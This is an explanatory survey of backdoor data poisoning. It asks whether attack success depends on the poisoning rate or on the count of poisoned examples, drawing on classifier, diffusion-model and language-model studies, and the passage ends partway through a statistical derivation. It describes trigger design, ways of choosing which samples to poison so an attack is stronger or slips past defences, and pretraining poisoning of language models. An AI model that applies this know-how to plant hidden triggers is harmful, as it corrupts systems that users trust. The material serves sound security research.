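# How the poisoning rate affects backdoor attack success in classifiers and in generative models

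## Backdoor poisoning and how its success is measured

A backdoor attack interferes with a model's training so that the finished model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen whenever a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a few bright pixels in the corner of a photograph, a pair of glasses on a face or a phrase in a prompt. The output the attacker wants when the trigger is present is called the target. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the training data so that the model learns to link the trigger to the target while it learns its normal task.

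The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first such attack, in *BadNets*. They copied some of the training images for a network that classifies handwritten digits, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and retrained the network. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. In every case the network gave the wrong digit for more than 99.9% of the images with the pixel, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a second experiment, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note caused a detector of US traffic signs to label 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

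### Rate and count

In a training set of 50,000 images in ten equal classes, an attacker might pick 500 images from nine of the classes, paste a small patch into the corner of each and relabel them all as "bird", the tenth class. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, here 500. The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that are poisoned, here 500 / 50,000, or 1%. If the developer then doubles the clean data from 49,500 images to 99,000, the rate falls to 500 / 99,500, or about 0.5%, while the count stays at 500.

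If a backdoor attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, developers can weaken the attack by adding clean data, and an attacker who wants to poison 1% of a billion examples has to supply ten million. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, adding clean data gives no protection. Large training sets would then be easier to attack than small ones, because they offer more places to hide the same 500 poisoned examples.

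An experiment on a dataset of fixed size cannot show whether attack success depends on the poisoning rate or on the number of poisoned examples, because the two change together. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, raising the rate from 1% to 2% also raises the count from 500 to 1,000. A curve of attack success against poisoning rate at a fixed dataset size is therefore also a curve of success against count. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points this out about one of its own experiments on language models, where lowering the rate also lowered the number of poisoned examples. To separate rate from count, an experimenter has to vary the amount of clean data independently. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that call software tools, uses 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean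 ones across 161 training runs, so the same count occurs at several different rates.

Published rates also need care because papers use different denominators. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) gives the rate as a share of a single class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so its 6% is 300 images, or 0.6% of the whole set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses this per-class definition for only some of the attacks it tests. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the data and left the originals in place, so poison equal to 10% of the original set makes up 9.1% of the enlarged one. For text, the denominator can be documents or tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), on speech classifiers, reports the number of poisoned samples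 instead of the rate, on the ground that the rate is tiny and varies between datasets. Reporting the number makes attacks on one dataset easier to compare, but it doesn't establish whether the number or the rate determines an attack's success.

### Attack success and clean performance

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target. Turner and colleagues count only inputs that do not already belong to the target class:

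ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | true label of x ≠ target ],

where f is the trained model and T pastes the trigger into the input x. In the example above, a test set of 10,000 images would contain 1,000 birds. The attacker pastes the patch into the other 9,000, and if the model answers "bird" for 8,550 of them the ASR is 95%. The restriction matters most at the bottom of the scale. If the birds stayed in, a perfectly accurate model that ignored the patch would still score 10%.

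Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, which for a classifier means its accuracy. An attacker needs both a high ASR and good clean performance. A model that answers "bird" to everything has an ASR of 100% but an accuracy of 10%, so nobody would deploy it. In the scenario Gu and colleagues considered, a customer pays someone else to train a network, tests it on held-out images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) defines an attack as successful only if the larger of the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs is of the same order as an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs. Flipping labels without a trigger fails this test because it visibly lowers accuracy, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*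 (2026) found, whereas backdoor poisoning mostly left accuracy near the baseline.

The two goals can conflict as the poisoning rate rises. In a first test on the digits, Gu and colleagues found that with a larger poisoned fraction, the network gave more triggered images the attacker's intended label but misclassified more clean ones. The attack already worked at 10%, and they did not search for the minimum rate. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the data, were enough. Beyond some point, extra poison adds almost no success, and this flat part of the rate curve is called saturation. Some flattening is inevitable because an ASR cannot exceed 100%, so the useful information is the rate at which it begins.

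### What the attacker controls

The worked example uses a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned images carry the trigger and a wrong label. Such images are easy to spot on inspection. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 images in this way, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were visibly mislabelled.

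In a clean-label attack the poisoned examples carry the trigger and a correct label, so an inspector sees a bird labelled "bird" with, at most, a faint mark on it. The correct label also makes the attack less effective. When Turner and colleagues pasted the trigger into correctly labelled images, poisoning a quarter of the target class (1,250 images) pushed the ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model could already recognise a bird by its features, so it relied little on the patch. They then distorted the images slightly to make the natural features harder to use, and with 75 distorted images the ASR passed 50% for half of the classes. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, so a rate curve for one kind is a poor guide to the other. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) adds that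 clean-label attacks are far harder to detect.

Backdoor attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes anything besides the data. In data-only poisoning, the attacker alters training examples but not the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the training procedure or the sampling. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a data-only attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set. About 50 poisoned images among roughly 600,000 photographs of faces, a rate of about 0.008%, gave an ASR above 90%. The original BadNets attacker was stronger: Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious trainer who could change anything about the training, and in some runs they adjusted the step size and batch size. Later authors nevertheless use "BadNets" to mean the data-only method of adding a patch to training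 images and giving them the wrong label.

The poisoning rate constrains attackers less when they control training. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) writes the objective of an attack as the average error on clean examples plus a weight times the average error on triggered ones. Under data-only poisoning with a fixed patch, that weight is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, or 500 / 49,500 in the worked example. An attacker who controls the loss can raise the weight directly, without adding poison. Such an attacker also has less need for stealth. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier work mostly kept to rates of 5% or lower because it assumed that an outsider can corrupt only a small part of the data, whereas a malicious model builder could poison all of it.

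### What the three kinds of model learn

A classifier learns from labeled inputs. For each input, it computes a probability for every class, and training adjusts its weights until these probabilities fit the labels. Its output is the most probable of a small number of classes, so a backdoor only has to associate the patch with one class.

A diffusion model is trained on real images to which a fixed procedure adds random noise in many small steps. The model learns to estimate the noise so that it can be removed. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and no single image is the correct output of a clean model for a given starting noise. Many diffusion models also take a text prompt that guides the process. The trigger can be in the starting noise or in the prompt. Chou, Chen and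 Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, fine-tuned a generator of celebrity faces so that noise with a pair of eyeglasses added to it produced a picture of a cat. They changed the training loss as well as the data.

A language model learns from running text by estimating, at each position, how probable every possible next token is. Training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. The model generates text by repeatedly choosing a token and appending it. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of documents, largely from the web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example requests and answers. Pretraining text has no separate label for an attacker to falsify. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, a poisoned document contains ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so the model can learn to produce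 gibberish after the trigger.

### Success for a label, an image and a text

With a label, success is a matter of yes or no: the classifier said "bird" or it did not. With an image it depends on what the attacker wanted. If the target is one particular picture, the natural measure is the mean squared error to the target (MSE). For a generated image ŷ and a target image y, each with d pixel values,

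MSE = (1/d) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower value means a stronger attack, and zero means a perfect copy. Chou and colleagues average it over 10,000 noise samples that contain the trigger.

Clean performance needs another measure, because an image made from fresh noise has no original to match. The usual choice is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced for an earlier family of image generators. It compares two sets of images as wholes. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the FID is then computed from the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features in each set:

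FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower FID is better, but the absolute figure depends heavily on the dataset. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports an FID of about 5.9 for an unpoisoned model trained on CIFAR-10 and about 46.5 for one trained on a different dataset. A poisoned generator's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a clean model trained on the same images.

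MSE is unsuitable when the target is not a single picture. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the targets of attacks on diffusion models into five types, compared with one for classifiers: a fixed image, a patch on the image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. If an attack aims to turn dogs into cats, any convincing cat counts as a success, so another model has to judge whether the image contains one. The measured ASR depends on which model is used. For one attack, it was 37.1% with an image classifier and 61.1% with the language model GPT-4o. An attack with a high ASR can also fail to preserve the rest of the prompt's content. Another attack produced the cat in 96.8% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o, but preserved only 5.5% of the other content. Lin and colleagues warn that most of their measures are comparable only within one type of target. Pan and colleagues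 use a definition of success that differs even more from the one for classifiers. In their experiments, the user types a normal prompt with no trigger, and the attack succeeds if the image contains the trigger patch or does not match the prompt.

Measures of success also vary for text. For the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues measure perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under a language model, and count an attack as successful if perplexity rises by more than 50 after the trigger. For an attack that makes the model switch from English to German, they use an ASR, the share of triggered outputs that change language, and define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not. *SilentCall* counts a backdoor as installed only if the ASR is at least 90%.

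These choices affect the shape of a rate curve. A classifier's output switches to the target class once that class becomes the most probable, so a gradual change inside the model can appear as a sudden jump in ASR, and a 90% cut-off makes the jump sharper. MSE, by contrast, changes with every small step towards the target image. Two curves can therefore differ in steepness even when the models respond to poison similarly, so a comparison between classifiers and generators has to rest on coarser questions: whether attack success rises with the poisoning rate, what makes it rise, and whether the share of poisoned examples still matters when the output is an image or a text, or only their number.

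## How success rises with the poisoning rate in image and text classifiers

To draw a rate curve, experimenters train the same classifier many times, changing only the amount of poison, and record the ASR of each finished model. In most published curves, the ASR starts near zero, climbs quickly over a narrow range of poisoning rates and then levels off, often close to 100%. The rate at which the climb occurs varies far more than the shape of the curve. When the trigger is a visible patch and the poisoned examples are mislabeled, the ASR usually levels off before poison makes up 1% of the training set. For some clean-label attacks, it is still climbing at 5%.

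### Wrong labels on images

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three image networks (ResNet-50, NasNet and NasNet-Mobile) on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 4,242 flower photographs. They compared four triggers: a black square in a fixed place, the same square in a random place, faint sine-wave stripes across the whole image, and a faint "low-variance" pattern computed from the dataset. In each run they replaced 10% of the images in the target class with poisoned images from the other classes, which on CIFAR-10 is about 1% of the training set.

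At this single poisoning rate, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 ranged from 6% to 90%, depending on the network and the trigger. The table gives the averages over all ten target classes.

| Network | Fixed square | Random square | Stripes | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |

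The best trigger on one dataset can be a poor one on another. With ResNet-50, the stripes reached an ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10. On the flower dataset they reached only 24%, even though the poisoning rate was about twice as high, while the fixed square reached 75%. The poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to the ASR unless the network, trigger and dataset are also known.

Truong and colleagues then varied the rate for NasNet on CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target because it had resisted the attack most. The stripes were already highly effective with poison in 2% of the truck class, or about 0.2% of the training set. The randomly placed square had only moderate success, even at rates the researchers call impractically high. These curves are noisy. The 44 runs were split among four triggers, about 11 each, so a point may come from a single trained model. In the table, NasNet's average with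 the stripes was only 63% at five times the 0.2% rate, although truck was supposed to be the hardest target.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* (Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports a coarser sweep with more runs. It covers 768 experiments on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The experiments used 50,000 training images from each dataset and poisoned 25, 300, 575 or 850 of them, which gives rates of 0.05% to 1.7%. The trigger was a square of random pixels in one of three sizes and four positions. When the poisoned images had wrong labels, the ASR was 100% from 300 images upwards on both datasets. With 25 images, it varied with the trigger and the network. Some positions worked well even with the smallest square, and the larger network, ResNet-9, was easier to backdoor than the smaller one, STRIPNet. No counts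 between 25 and 300 were tested, so the sweep doesn't show how the ASR rose between them.

He, Xing and colleagues (2023) measured that lower range in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*. They trained another network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger. When they poisoned randomly chosen images, 50 of them (0.1%) gave an ASR of 97.2%, 250 gave 98.4% and 500 gave 99.9%, so almost all of the rise must happen below 50 images. Their main rate sweep gave lower ASRs of 91.8% at 0.1%, 93.6% at 0.2%, 96.7% at 0.5% and 98.4% at 1%, because there they chose images that a defender would find harder to detect and accepted a somewhat weaker attack.

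In other settings, the rise in ASR occurs at higher poisoning rates. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) describes an attack in which a neural network generates the trigger. Across poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, the ASR rose on all four image datasets tested, and more on those with many classes. On GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset, it rose by 9.64 percentage points.

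An even less conspicuous trigger requires a still higher poisoning rate. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) attacks object detectors, which find and label every object in a scene. Its trigger is a spatial relation, such as a person standing under an umbrella, and the attacker changes only the labels of images that already contain the relation. The attack was effective only when more than 0.9% of the 118,287 training photographs were poisoned, or roughly 1,065 images.

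### Wrong labels on text

The most complete published table for text is in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019). An LSTM is a network that reads text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. Dai and Chen trained one on 10,000 IMDB film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. To poison a negative review, they inserted a fixed sentence at a random point and changed the label to positive. The shortest trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", and two others extended it to 10 and 15 words. They trained five models for each setting and tested each model on 300 negative reviews that contained the trigger.

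| Poisoning rate | Poison count | ASR, 5 words | ASR, 10 words | ASR, 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 2% | 200 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 3% | 300 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 4% | 400 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

For the shortest trigger, the second 50 poisoned reviews raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 24 percentage points. The next 100 added 15 points, the 100 after that added 2.5, and the last 200 added nothing. A longer trigger needs fewer poisoned reviews to reach the same ASR. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the 15-word sentence had an ASR 21 points higher than the 5-word one, but from 3% upwards all three triggers were within about a point of one another. The paper's headline figure, an ASR of about 95% at a poisoning rate of 1%, holds only for the longest sentence.

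Koffas and colleagues found the same dependence on the rate and the trigger length in two convolutional networks, which look for short patterns of words. They poisoned about 0.25% to 1% of the training texts in two datasets, IMDB reviews and AG News articles. In one network the ASR never passed 80%, even with wrong labels. This network averages its features over the whole text, so the effect of a trigger of one to four words is diluted by the rest of the text. Koffas and colleagues attribute the low ceiling to the simplicity of the model, which cannot easily fit a small group of unusual examples.

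### Floor, steep rise and saturation

The left end of a rate curve is its floor, the ASR of a model trained without poison. The floor is rarely zero, because an ordinary classifier sometimes gives the target label by mistake. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of attacks that corrupt only labels, measured the floor directly by training on clean labels and then adding the trigger to 1,000 test images. The clean model labelled 0.1% of trucks as deer, but 6.1% of dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore be evidence of a backdoor for trucks labelled as deer, but ordinary error for dogs labelled as cats. The floor can be higher still in a task with two classes. Dai and Chen do not give one, but their clean LSTM misclassified 15.5% of reviews, so their floor is probably roughly that high.

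The curve rises steeply just above the floor, so a sweep that starts beyond the steep part will look flat. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, for example, trained three simple classifiers (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest) on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and on 8,000 images from Fashion-MNIST. The attack pasted a white 3-by-3-pixel square into 5%, 10% or 20% of the images and gave them the label of one fixed class. The ASR lay between 96.7% and 100% in every run, and the largest change across the sweep was about two points, for logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST. The sweep started too high to show how much the poisoning rate matters. Its lowest rate already meant 400 poisoned images, more than Koffas and colleagues needed for an ASR of 100% on a training set six times as large. Dai and Chen's table would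 also look flat if it began at 3%.

*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists the poisoning rates used in earlier work on image backdoors. Of the 18 studies with a listed rate, nine used no rate below 10%, and only two used a rate below 1%.

Differences in the range of poisoning rates tested may also explain why two studies disagree about what affects attack success most. Koffas and colleagues conclude that the poisoning rate has more influence than any other attack property they varied. Abad and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers and conclude that trigger size matters more than the rate. The first group's image experiments start at a rate of 0.05%, where the ASR can still rise a lot, while the second group's cover 0.5% to 2%. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% is 250 images, which is usually enough for a patch with wrong labels to reach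 most of its maximum ASR, so raising the rate further has less effect. The second group also fine-tuned pretrained networks, which may have contributed to the difference.

Saturation points vary widely when expressed as poisoning rates. For a patch on CIFAR-10, the curve is nearly flat from 0.1%. For an LSTM on film reviews, it flattens between 2% and 3%. In one of Koffas and colleagues' experiments, on classifying molecules represented as graphs, the ASR stopped improving noticeably only at 15%. The numbers of poisoned examples are much closer together: at most about 50 images, 200 to 300 reviews and about 200 graphs, since the graph training set had only some 1,333 examples. The umbrella trigger does not fit this pattern, because it needed more than 1,000 images to be effective at all. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models, triggers and tasks differ as well as the dataset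 sizes.

An experiment on speech by Koffas and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples. They used two versions of a collection of one-second recordings, one with 10 spoken words and one with 30, and a short, high-pitched tone as the trigger. They poisoned 50 to 200 recordings in the smaller set and 137 to 547 in the larger one, so the rate ranged from about 0.4% to 1.5% in both. For an LSTM, the ASR was higher on the larger set at comparable rates, and they suggest that the larger number of poisoned recordings was the reason. But the larger set also had three times as many classes, so the result supports this explanation without establishing it.

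### Why correct labels slow the rise

Training changes a classifier most on the examples it gets wrong. An image of a dog with a patch, labelled "bird", produces a large error, which the model can reduce by giving weight to the patch. A correctly labelled image of a bird with the same patch produces a small error because the model can already recognise the bird. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, similarly explain that the content of a poisoned text already fits its label, so the model can predict the label without the trigger.

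If this is right, the curve should rise most slowly where a class is easiest to recognise without the trigger. Koffas and colleagues' results fit this prediction. On Fashion-MNIST, where 300 wrongly labelled images were enough for an ASR of 100%, even 850 correctly labelled ones had little effect. They believe the networks learn the distinctive features of each type of clothing so easily that the patch has little influence. The clean-label attack worked much better on CIFAR-10, which they attribute mainly to its colour images, where the patch can carry information in three channels instead of one. With the largest patch the curve had flattened by 575 images, while with the smallest it was still rising at 850.

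They found a similar contrast between the two text datasets. The clean-label attack succeeded on IMDB reviews, where only a few words carry the sentiment, without a very large share of poisoned reviews. It needed more poison on AG News, where many of the words in an article reveal its topic. On the speech recordings it failed almost completely at every rate they tried. The clean-label curves for clothing and speech are nearly flat, but this does not show that more poison would be useless, because a curve can look flat before its steep rise as well as after it.

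Other researchers have had to use very high poisoning rates to get clean-label attacks to work. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* needed successful attacks to test a defence. Two standard clean-label attacks, SIG and CL, reached an ASR of only 48.18% and 1.78% when 10% of the target class carried the trigger, so the study raised the figure to half of the class.

Kirci and Gursoy provide the most detailed clean-label sweep for text, testing seven rates from 0.5% to 10% on three datasets. The attacker rewrites the chosen texts in Biblical English, a style that serves as the trigger, and leaves the labels alone. On IMDB (22,500 training reviews), the ASR was already close to 100% at a rate of 1% to 2%. On HateSpeech (7,703 comments that annotators had marked as hateful or clean), it rose from zero at 0.5% to about 60% at 10%. It also climbed slowly on SST2 (6,920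 sentences from film reviews). The HateSpeech and SST2 curves both began to flatten after 5%. At a rate of 2%, with the pretrained language model BERT as the classifier, the attack reached 99% on IMDB, 31% on SST2 and 21% on HateSpeech.

Text length is a likely reason for the gap. An IMDB review in this experiment averages 234 words, compared with 18 or 19 for a text in the other two datasets. A whole review in Biblical English therefore contains far more of the trigger than a single sentence does, and Dai and Chen had found that longer triggers need less poison. The three curves also look more alike when compared by the number of poisoned texts instead of the poisoning rate. They bend at about 225 to 450 reviews on IMDB, 350 sentences on SST2 and 390 comments on HateSpeech. However, the curves still flatten at very different heights, so the count cannot be the only factor.

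Correct labels make a given trigger harder to learn, but they don't set a minimum poisoning rate, and a well-designed trigger can make up for much of the difficulty. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label attack whose trigger pattern comes from a fixed formula, so the attacker doesn't need to train a model or see the data. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel changed by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels, 20 poisoned images (0.04% of the dataset) gave an ASR of 95.72% in the best case. Most of the dirty-label sweeps above didn't test so few images. On IN-100, a larger dataset with 100 classes, 520 images (0.4%) gave more than 83%, with changes of up to 16 levels.

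### Which examples the attacker poisons

With the same trigger and number of poisoned examples, attack success can vary widely depending on which examples are poisoned. Kirci and Gursoy used this to improve clean-label attacks. They trained a substitute model on the data and recorded the probability it assigned to the target label for each text in the target class. Their best method poisons the texts with the lowest probabilities. The content of these texts is weak evidence for their label, so a new model trained on them is more likely to rely on the trigger.

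At a poisoning rate of 2%, this method raised the average ASR from 42.2% with random selection to 67.7%, across 48 combinations of four classifiers, three datasets and four triggers. Some gains were much larger, such as the rise from 6.5% to 93.9% with BERT on IMDB and a few nonsense words as the trigger. With an LSTM on HateSpeech, however, three of the four triggers became slightly less effective.

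The average probably overstates the benefit. In six of the 48 runs with random selection, the ASR was exactly zero and the clean accuracy was exactly 86.0% on HateSpeech or 49.9% on SST2. A model that gives every text the same label would produce this pattern, so training seems to have failed in those runs. Without these six combinations, the ASR averages about 48% for random selection and 68% for the chosen texts, which is still a gain of 20 percentage points without any additional poison.

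With wrong labels, choosing ambiguous examples lowers the ASR instead. He and colleagues also used a substitute model, but they chose images from other classes for which the model's predicted probability of the target class was nearly as high as that of the true class. They poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.2%. With a patch as the trigger, the ASR was 99.9% for random images and 93.6% for ambiguous ones. With a trigger blended into the whole image, it was 89.7% for random images and 86.5% for ambiguous ones.

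The two results are compatible if a poisoned example's effect depends on how much the model must rely on the trigger to fit the label. If a model mistakes a badly written positive review for a negative one, it must rely on the trigger even though the "positive" label is correct. When an attacker labels a picture of a dog "bird", the model relies on the trigger less if the dog already looks rather like a bird. He and colleagues describe this second case in terms of the boundary between the two classes, which barely moves when an image already close to it is relabelled.

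They accepted the weaker attack, which used ambiguous images, because it was harder to remove. The spectral signatures defence discards training examples whose internal features are unusual for their class. After this defence, the attack with random images had an ASR of 0.5%, compared with 20.2% for the attack with ambiguous images. A defence also changes how much an attacker gains from more poison. Under spectral signatures, raising the number of ambiguous images from 50 to 500 increased the ASR only from 18.7% to 24.2%.

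Attackers who care only about success can favour images that the model learns and then forgets during training, an earlier method that He and colleagues also tested. It raised the ASR of the patch attack from 97.2% to 99.7% with 50 poisoned images, and that of the blended trigger from 89.7% to 93.1% with 100. The gain for the patch is small because random selection already comes close to 100%.

Which classes the poisoned images come from can matter even more. Truong and colleagues compared attacks that took all their poisoned images from one class with attacks that spread them over every class except the target, keeping the poisoning rate the same. On CIFAR-10, with the striped trigger, spreading them out raised the ASR from 58% to 97% for ResNet-50, from 27% to 73% for NasNet and from 40% to 85% for NasNet-Mobile. They suggest that a model learns the trigger better when it appears on many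 kinds of image that all lead to the same label.

### Clean performance at higher rates

Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes as the ASR climbs from its floor to saturation. Koffas and colleagues measured 89.99% for an unpoisoned ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 89.74% after adding wrong labels and a patch to 850 images. The second figure is an average over all trigger sizes and positions, and the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. Dai and Chen's LSTM scored 84.50% without poison and between 83.49% and 84.43% with it, and showed no clear downward trend as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 5%. In the traffic-sign experiment, the ASR rose by 9.64 points while accuracy fell by 0.40 points. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore see almost no difference between a model on which the trigger has no effect and one on which it works nearly every time.

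Clean accuracy can drop noticeably even at low poisoning rates. He and colleagues report that ResNet18's clean accuracy fell from 95.5% without poisoning to 92.5% with 100 randomly chosen poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.2%. That three-point loss is much larger than the other sweeps would suggest. When they chose ambiguous images instead, accuracy was 95.1%, which they explain by saying that ambiguous images barely move the boundary between the classes.

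The loss of accuracy becomes easier to see at higher poisoning rates, though it depends on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, no classifier lost more than 0.7 points of accuracy at a rate of 5% or 10%. At 20%, the linear support vector machine lost 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, while the random forest lost only 0.1. The ASR was already above 99% for both models at the lowest rate, so the additional poison barely improved the attack.

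It also matters whether the attacker adds poisoned examples or replaces clean ones with them. Truong and colleagues kept the size of each class constant by removing one genuine image of a truck, the target class, for every poisoned image they added. As the poisoning rate rose, NasNet's accuracy fell steadily on validation data with the same mixture of poison, which they attribute to the shrinking number of genuine trucks. Some attacks alter more of the training data than their poisoning rate indicates. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, distorts additional images but keeps their labels correct, so that the model learns to respond only to one particular warp. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, where the models were trained with a defence, accuracy under WaNet dropped once the rate passed 30%. At a rate of 50%, only 30% of the training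 images were unaltered.

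## A statistical explanation of the poisoning rate's effect

Attack success rises with the poisoning rate partly because of simple arithmetic. If only 0.1% of the training examples carry the trigger, a model can get every one of them wrong and still have an overall error of 0.1%. The higher the poisoning rate, the more a low overall error guarantees about the model's error on triggered inputs. Wang and colleagues use this observation to derive mathematical limits on the error of a poisoned model. Their theory is about the share of poisoned examples, but under some conditions the limits depend only on the number of poisoned examples.

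### The training set as a mixture

Wang and colleagues consider a task with two labels, 0 and 1. An input is a list of p numbers, such as pixel values or features that a network has already extracted. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds the same trigger η (another list of p numbers) to its input and sets its label to 0, the target, whatever the label was before. This is data-only poisoning. The learner's examples then come from a mixture of two distributions,

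μ_poi = (1 − ρ) μ_cl + ρ μ_bd,

where μ_cl is the distribution of clean examples and μ_bd that of triggered ones. The poisoning rate ρ is the weight of the triggered part.

The model estimates the probability of label 1 for each input. Wang and colleagues measure its error by comparing this estimate with the ideal one and averaging over inputs and possible training sets. This error can fall to zero as the training set grows, even if some labels are inherently uncertain. In an appendix to the published version, they sketch how to extend the method to more than two labels and to clean-label attacks, but they don't prove new bounds for either.

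### How the rate limits the error

Let E be a model's average error over the whole mixture, E_cl its error on the clean part and E_bd its error on the triggered part. Then

E = (1 − ρ) E_cl + ρ E_bd.

Neither error can be negative, so each term on the right is at most E. Dividing by the weights gives the core inequality:

E_bd ≤ E / ρ and E_cl ≤ E / (1 − ρ).

| Poisoning rate | Triggered error is at most | Clean error is at most |
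|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × E | 1.25 × E |
| 1% | 100 × E | 1.01 × E |
| 0.1% | 1,000 × E | 1.001 × E |

With an overall error of 0.1%, the triggered error can be at most 0.5% at a poisoning rate of 20%, 10% at a rate of 1%, and 100% at a rate of 0.1%. The limit on clean error changes little over the same range, which is consistent with the experiments on classifiers, where the ASR rose steeply while accuracy stayed nearly constant. The factor 1 / (1 − ρ) only gives an upper limit on clean error and does not predict how much poison harms clean performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, find that a language model's perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poisoning rate.

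The ceiling on triggered error can also be far too high, because it allows for all of the model's mistakes falling on triggered inputs. We can check this against an experiment that Wang and colleagues added to the published version. They pasted a very faint patch, 2 by 2 pixels with a brightness of 5 out of 255, onto handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 99%. The last column below is calculated from the two columns before it by applying the core inequality to ordinary error rates. At a rate of 5%, for example, the overall error is 2%, so the ceiling is 2% / 0.05 = 40%.

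| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR | Ceiling on triggered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 41% | none |
| 1% | 98% | 92% | none |
| 5% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| 10% | 98% | 99% | 19% |
| 50% | 98% | 100% | 2% |
| 90% | 94% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 42% | 100% | 0.6% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the inequality does not rule out complete failure of the attack, yet the attack succeeded on 92% of the triggered digits. At 5%, the error on triggered digits was 2%, while the inequality's upper limit was 40%. The inequality correctly implies that higher rates make the attack more successful, but success rose steeply at much lower rates in the experiment than the inequality suggests. Clean accuracy held at 98% until half of the data was poisoned and collapsed only when almost no clean examples remained.

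### Inputs that could be clean or triggered

The core inequality compares the model with the ideal model for the mixture, but the attacker wants a model that outputs the target on every triggered input. The ideal model differs from this goal when a triggered input could also be a clean one. For example, if the trigger is a yellow square, some genuine stop signs will have yellow stickers on them, so even an ideal model has to assign some probability to both the target and the correct label.

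Bayes' rule gives the weights. Suppose that an input is R times as likely under the triggered distribution as under the clean one. The probability that it came from the triggered part of the mixture is then

ρR / (1 − ρ + ρR).

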